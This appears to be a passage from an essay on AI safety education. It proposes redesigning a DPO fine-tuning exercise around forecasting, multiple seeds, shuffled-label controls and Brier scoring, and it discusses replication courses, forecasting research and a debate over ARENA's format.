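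The students first work out how many participants they need, because a failure to replicate with too few would be inconclusive. In the MIT course, pairs of students then collect data for three weeks, from about 100 people for a short survey or about 20 for a lab experiment. Frank and Saxe consider more than half of the projects good enough to count as real replications. They also think students take more care when the answer is unknown, but this is their impression as teachers, and they didn't compare their classes with any others. The classes have to be small, and they take more of the teachers' time than an ordinary seminar.

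Results from the Stanford course show how uncertain these projects are. *Eleven years of student replication projects* (Boyce, Mathur and Frank, 2023) covers 176 replications that the course's students ran between 2011 and 2022. Raters judged 49% of them successful, although the students had generally expected success. Where effect sizes were comparable, the median fell from 0.61 standard deviations in the original studies to 0.28 in the replications.

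A student can learn much more from a project that succeeds half the time than from a notebook that succeeds 95% of the time. But when the project fails, she may not find out why. Boyce and colleagues suspect that some replications failed because they had too few participants or participants who rushed, and that others failed because the original studies had weak methods. They couldn't identify the cause of many of the failures, perhaps most.

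A course at the University of Amsterdam is closer to alignment teaching. *Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency* (Lucic, Bleeker and colleagues, 2021) describes a compulsory month of full-time work for about 150 master's students in AI each year. Groups of three or four choose from 10 to 15 recent papers that staff have checked for feasibility. They reimplement the code and check how far the published results hold. If the original code is available, they also have to extend the work, much like the Harvard students who replicated papers with a twist. In the second year, 30 of the 32 groups submitted their reports to an international reproducibility challenge, encouraged by a 5% bonus on their grades. The challenge accepted 23 reports in all, nine of them from the course.

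Several students said the project had changed how they read research. One said they would be "more critical from now on", and another called it eye-opening to see how poorly other people's research was done. Lucic and colleagues selected these comments and didn't test whether students had become better at telling sound papers from unsound ones. The students may have become more distrustful of all papers without getting better at judging them.

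One of the challenge's reviewers complained that a group had failed to reproduce the original results without making clear whether its code or a difference in set-up was to blame. The Amsterdam course had a way to find out, because the staff assigned the same paper to several groups to save the teaching assistants work. A class could use this arrangement to check its own results. If four groups write their code independently and all fail in the same way, a bug is less likely to be the cause.

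### Scoring a forecast

A replication project gives a student one result after weeks of work, but she needs many results to find out how well calibrated her forecasts are. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) studied people who made dozens of forecasts in four yearly tournaments, sponsored by the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. Each year the volunteers could choose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. A randomly chosen group first took a tutorial of less than an hour, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened in the past, average independent estimates and adjust their forecasts to new evidence.

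The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, its simplest version is

score = (f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a learner trains a model ten times with different seeds, and six of the runs beat the baseline, meaning that they give more safe answers than the starting model.

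| Her forecast for every run | Score on each of the 6 that beat the baseline | Score on each of the 4 that didn't | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

She was right more often than not when she forecast 90%, but the four failures cost her so much that she would have done better to say 50%. If a share p of the runs beat the baseline, the average score is

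p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

With p = 0.6, the first term is 0.24, which she can't reduce because it comes from differences between runs that she can't predict. The second term is the penalty for forecasting a probability other than p, which is 0.09 for a forecast of 90%. Since that penalty disappears only when f equals p, she does best on average by stating what she believes. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) calls scoring rules with this property "strictly proper". Like Chang and colleagues, it uses an older version of the score that adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", so its values are twice as high.

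The trained forecasters were more accurate in every tournament. Chang and colleagues put the improvement at 6% to 11%, though their figures for the second year show 12%, with average scores of 0.34 for trained forecasters and 0.39 for untrained ones on the doubled scale. The improvement was about half a standard deviation in the first two years and about 0.3 in the last two, which is modest but worthwhile for an hour of training.

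The feedback can't explain the gap, because both groups could see their scores. Untrained people who came back for another year were no more accurate than untrained newcomers. The comparison wasn't randomised, but it suggests that just showing learners their Brier scores won't achieve much. A course should also teach them how to make better forecasts. The most promising method was to start from similar past cases. Forecasters who explained their reasoning this way tended to be more accurate, though they chose for themselves when to use it. For a learner about to run DPO, the similar cases are earlier runs with the same settings.

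### The DPO exercise, rebuilt

The exercise below is an illustration with invented results, and nobody has tested it in a class. It starts from the familiar two-hour DPO notebook with a one-billion-parameter chat model. A teacher wouldn't have to write the code from scratch. In *Q&A 2*, Lambert points to runnable experiments for five chapters of his book, each with settings to vary and a question to answer, and he recommends DPO as one of the two to start with.

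The learner first runs the original notebook once, with settings known to work, to check her code. Then she switches to a version with only 200 preference pairs and 100 test requests. Staff have run this version often enough to know how its scores vary, but they leave the expected results out of the notebook.

Before training, she writes down the probability that a run will beat the baseline, with a reason. She also writes down the probability that the real preference labels will produce more safe answers than shuffled ones. Like the students who predicted the outcome of physics demonstrations, she has a fair chance of being wrong.

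She then trains with five seeds that staff have assigned and reports all five scores. Because she didn't choose the seeds, she can't keep trying new ones until the score looks right. As a control, she trains five more models on the same pairs after the notebook has reversed the labels on a random half of them. The work on spurious rewards shows why such a control matters. Suppose she gets these results:

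| Model | Safe answers out of 100 | Average | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 65 | 65 | |
| DPO with real labels | 64, 69, 72, 75, 80 | 72 | 6.0 |
| DPO with shuffled labels | 62, 66, 69, 70, 73 | 68 | 4.2 |

With the usual notebook she would have had one of the scores in the second row. Had it been the 80, she might have written that DPO made the model safer by 15 points, and had it been the 64, that DPO doesn't work. With all ten runs, she can see that training on real labels added 7 points on average and that shuffled labels added 3. The labels themselves seem to be worth 4 points, with a standard error of

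√(6.04²/5 + 4.18²/5) ≈ 3.3 points

With samples this small, she should multiply the standard error by about 2.36 instead of 1.96, so the 95% interval runs from about −4 to +12. A good conclusion would be: "Real labels gave four more safe answers than shuffled ones, but five seeds of each are too few to tell whether the labels helped." She should read some of the answers and try a few harmless requests before she trusts even this conclusion.

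#### Two unlabelled comparisons

Staff also give her two more sets of results. Each contains five scores from "method A" and five from "method B", and she has to say how likely it is that the two methods differ at all. In one set they don't differ, because staff took ten runs with identical settings from an earlier class and divided them at random. In the other, method B trained on the same pairs as method A but with every label reversed, which makes a large difference. She doesn't know how many of the sets contain a real difference.

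The set with no real difference will often appear to have one. If scores from identical settings have a standard deviation of 5 points, two averages of five runs will be at least 4 points apart about a fifth of the time. Two single runs will be that far apart more than half the time. A learner who has explained why method A is better, and then finds out that both groups of scores came from identical settings, has a concrete reason to check the spread next time.

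#### What earns marks

Students earn marks for a reasoned forecast, for reporting every run, for a correct interval and for a conclusion that fits it, but not for a high safety score or for matching a curve. Staff also have to accept some wrong answers, because a 95% interval will exclude zero in about one in 20 comparisons where nothing differs. In a class of 40 making such comparisons, about two students will report a difference that isn't there, even though they made no mistake.

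Staff should return the Brier scores without grading them, because luck has too much influence on scores from only a few forecasts. If each run has a 60% chance of beating the baseline, someone who says 90% will outscore someone who says 60% on a single run 60% of the time. After ten runs, the 90% forecaster will still be ahead about 17% of the time. A prize for the best score would make this worse by giving students a reason to gamble on extreme forecasts. Chang and colleagues paid their forecasters for taking part, regardless of accuracy.

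### What the extra runs cost

The learner trains ten models in the new version, compared with one in the usual notebook. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports safety training runs of about 30 minutes on a single H200 graphics processor. A one-billion-parameter model with 200 pairs should need much less time, so ten minutes per run, including the test, is a cautious guess. Ten runs would then take an hour and 40 minutes and cost less than $6 at the H100 prices that Stanford's course listed in 2025. At 30 minutes each, they would take five hours and cost up to about $17. The judge also has to label about 1,100 answers, compared with 200 for a single run with the same test.

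The processor can do most of this while students read answers or take a break. Students' time is more limited, and writing forecasts, calculating the interval, judging the unlabelled comparisons and discussing the results might add two hours to the original two.

A class can save most of the computing by pooling its runs. In a class of 24, each student trains one model with real labels and one with shuffled labels, which takes about 20 minutes, and enters both scores in a shared table, giving the class 24 runs of each kind. If the averages and spreads are the same as in the example, the standard error falls from 3.3 points to 1.5 and the interval narrows to between 1 and 7 points. That would be enough to show that the labels helped, which no student could have done with her own ten runs.

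Pooling works only if the runs are independent and nobody drops runs because of their scores. Staff have to give each student a different seed, because if everyone kept the notebook's default, the table would contain nearly the same run 24 times. Students should check their code before looking at their scores, and the class should drop a run only if it fails one of those checks. The pooled interval also applies only to these 100 requests. If each student drew her own 100 from a larger bank and used them for both of her models, the differences would also reflect the choice of requests.

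### Exercises or research sprints

Some people in AI safety would replace exercises altogether. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* sets out four one-week research sprints. The first three would cover interpretability, evaluations and fine-tuning, and the last would cover software engineering or a topic of the participant's choice. An optional week beforehand would cover research tools and planning. Applicants would have to study ARENA's existing notebooks on their own and pass a test on them.

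The main complaint is that ARENA's exercises have a "black-and-white correct answer" and come with unit tests, short programs that check whether each function works. According to the proposal, this removes the uncertainty and decisions that make up real research. In the discussion below it, the author adds that participants mostly use the training settings they are given and have no time to learn to tell when those settings are the problem.

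The complaint about settings is fair. Unit tests remove doubts only about the code, but they are still useful because they make a bad safety score harder to dismiss as a bug. The rebuilt DPO exercise keeps its unit tests and does not predetermine the result.

ARENA's programme lead welcomed the sprints as a separate programme but not as a replacement. The lead expected a less structured course to need more help from teaching assistants, whereas the sprints were meant to run without them. The lead conceded that four weeks of sprints would probably be more effective for people who already knew the material. But such applicants might be hard to find, because people generally struggle to get through the notebooks alone.

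The commenters disagreed about how serious that problem is. One calculated that a disciplined person who spent a day on a notebook every two weeks would need most of a year to qualify. The author replied that a few of the notebooks contain most of the value. Some people do finish alone. Zhang (2026), in *My Experience Self-Studying The ARENA Program*, rates the program 9 out of 10 but found that studying alone could be isolating. Zhang is a software engineer who had encountered machine learning during a master's degree, so this doesn't show that a typical applicant would finish alone.

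Another commenter thought a week was too short for participants to catch up on a subject and also do research in it, and that they would feel lost unless organisers provided narrow projects of 20 to 30 hours with concrete goals. If so, staff would again be making many of the decisions that the proposal would leave to participants. On the other side, a former participant argued that the hard parts of research are asking good questions and designing good experiments, whereas ARENA mainly teaches the technical skills, which coding agents are taking over.

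Neither side could cite a comparison of the two formats, and the author and the programme lead agreed that the benefit was hard to measure. A sprint has more uncertainty than a notebook, but it often ends without an answer. A team that mistakes noise for an effect in a one-week project may never find out. The ARENA participants who repaired a misaligned model with optimistic essays designed their own experiment, and a reader had to point out the missing control in a comment. In the rebuilt exercise, staff know the answer from many earlier runs, so they can tell a learner when she was wrong.

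Courses can use more than one format. ARENA kept three main taught weeks and a final project week in its May and June 2026 run, so a half-day exercise about noise could come just before the projects. Learners who want a sprint can also find one elsewhere. The non-profit Apart Research has run more than 50 weekend sprints, with over 8,700 participants and 1,700 submitted projects, according to its *About* page. Its next, the *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), runs online from 11 to 13 December and is about distinguishing rogue AI agents from ones that people are steering.

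### Early success, short days and cynicism

The learner starts with the original notebook because beginners need to see something work first. Lucic and colleagues believe that their replication projects would not be feasible for students without programming experience and some theory. The Amsterdam students had taken four courses in machine learning and related subjects and met experienced assistants twice a week, and they still needed help, mostly with code. The rebuilt exercise requires less because the code already works and only the result is in doubt, but it would still be a poor choice for someone's first day.

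Lack of time is harder to get around. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* puts a day's work at about 5.5 to 6.5 hours. Many notebooks already contain more than a day's material, and ARENA advises participants to skip exercises or look at solutions when they have to. Another two hours would take up about a third of the day, so a teacher would have to cut something else. She could drop a second training method, because a class that has run DPO carefully may learn more than one that has run DPO and PPO once each. With only half an hour to spare, she could keep just the forecast and the unlabelled comparisons, which need no new training.

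Students who see one disappointing result after another might also decide that no safety method works, or that all research is unreliable. The comments from Amsterdam suggest that this could happen. For *How (and Whether) to Teach Undergraduates About the Replication Crisis*, Chopik, Bremner and colleagues (2018) surveyed psychology students before and after a one-hour lecture on findings in their field that other researchers couldn't reproduce. Afterwards the students trusted psychological studies slightly less, but they also thought psychology had more in common with the natural sciences. A slight loss of trust may be reasonable if about half of psychology findings fail to replicate, but weeks of failed experiments could reduce trust much more than a lecture does.

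The exercise includes the reversed labels partly because a student who has decided that every difference is noise will miss a large real one. Suppose staff used more of these comparisons, half of them with a real difference. If she always put the chance of a real difference at 10%, her average Brier score would be 0.41, worse than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%. Pooling also helps, because it shows her that a question her own runs left open can be settled with more data. Teachers should also insist on the distinction between "the labels made no difference" and "these runs can't show whether they did".

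### How to test the redesign

All of this is a guess until somebody compares the rebuilt exercise with an ordinary notebook. A course could randomly assign half its students to the rebuilt exercise and half to the usual one. The second group should spend the extra two hours on another standard exercise, so that more practice alone can't explain a difference between the groups. After the trial, each group could do the other version.

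About two weeks later, all the students would take the same test of 20 unlabelled comparisons from a method that neither group had studied. Half of the comparisons would have a real difference. Staff would calculate each student's average Brier score and count false alarms and missed effects separately, because a group that had only become cynical would have fewer false alarms but miss more real effects.

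The test should include a task whose instructions don't mention seeds, controls or intervals. Students could get a small set of results and write a paragraph on whether the method works. Markers who don't know which exercise each student did would record whether the student raised any of these points unprompted. Leaving out marks and reminders would reduce a weakness of the physics study, whose trained students had earned marks for writing such things down.

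The trial would need more people than most bootcamps have. If the exercise improved scores by half a standard deviation, about as much as the forecasting tutorial did in its first two years, an 80% chance of detecting the effect would require

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/0.5² ≈ 63 students per group

or 126 in all. ARENA's recent runs had 26 to 29 participants each, so it would need about five of them, while a course as large as Amsterdam's could do it in a year. An improvement of 0.3 standard deviations, as in the later tournaments, would take about 350 students. The numbers rise further if students work in pairs, because partners influence each other and staff would have to assign both to the same version. With a correlation of 0.3 between partners' scores, 126 becomes about 164.

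Large online courses have enough learners, but many of them never finish. If the rebuilt exercise is harder, more struggling students may give up, and those who remain would look better than the group doing the original exercise even if they had learned nothing extra. Staff should therefore invite everyone assigned to either version to take the test, including people who abandoned the exercise, and report how many dropped out of each version.
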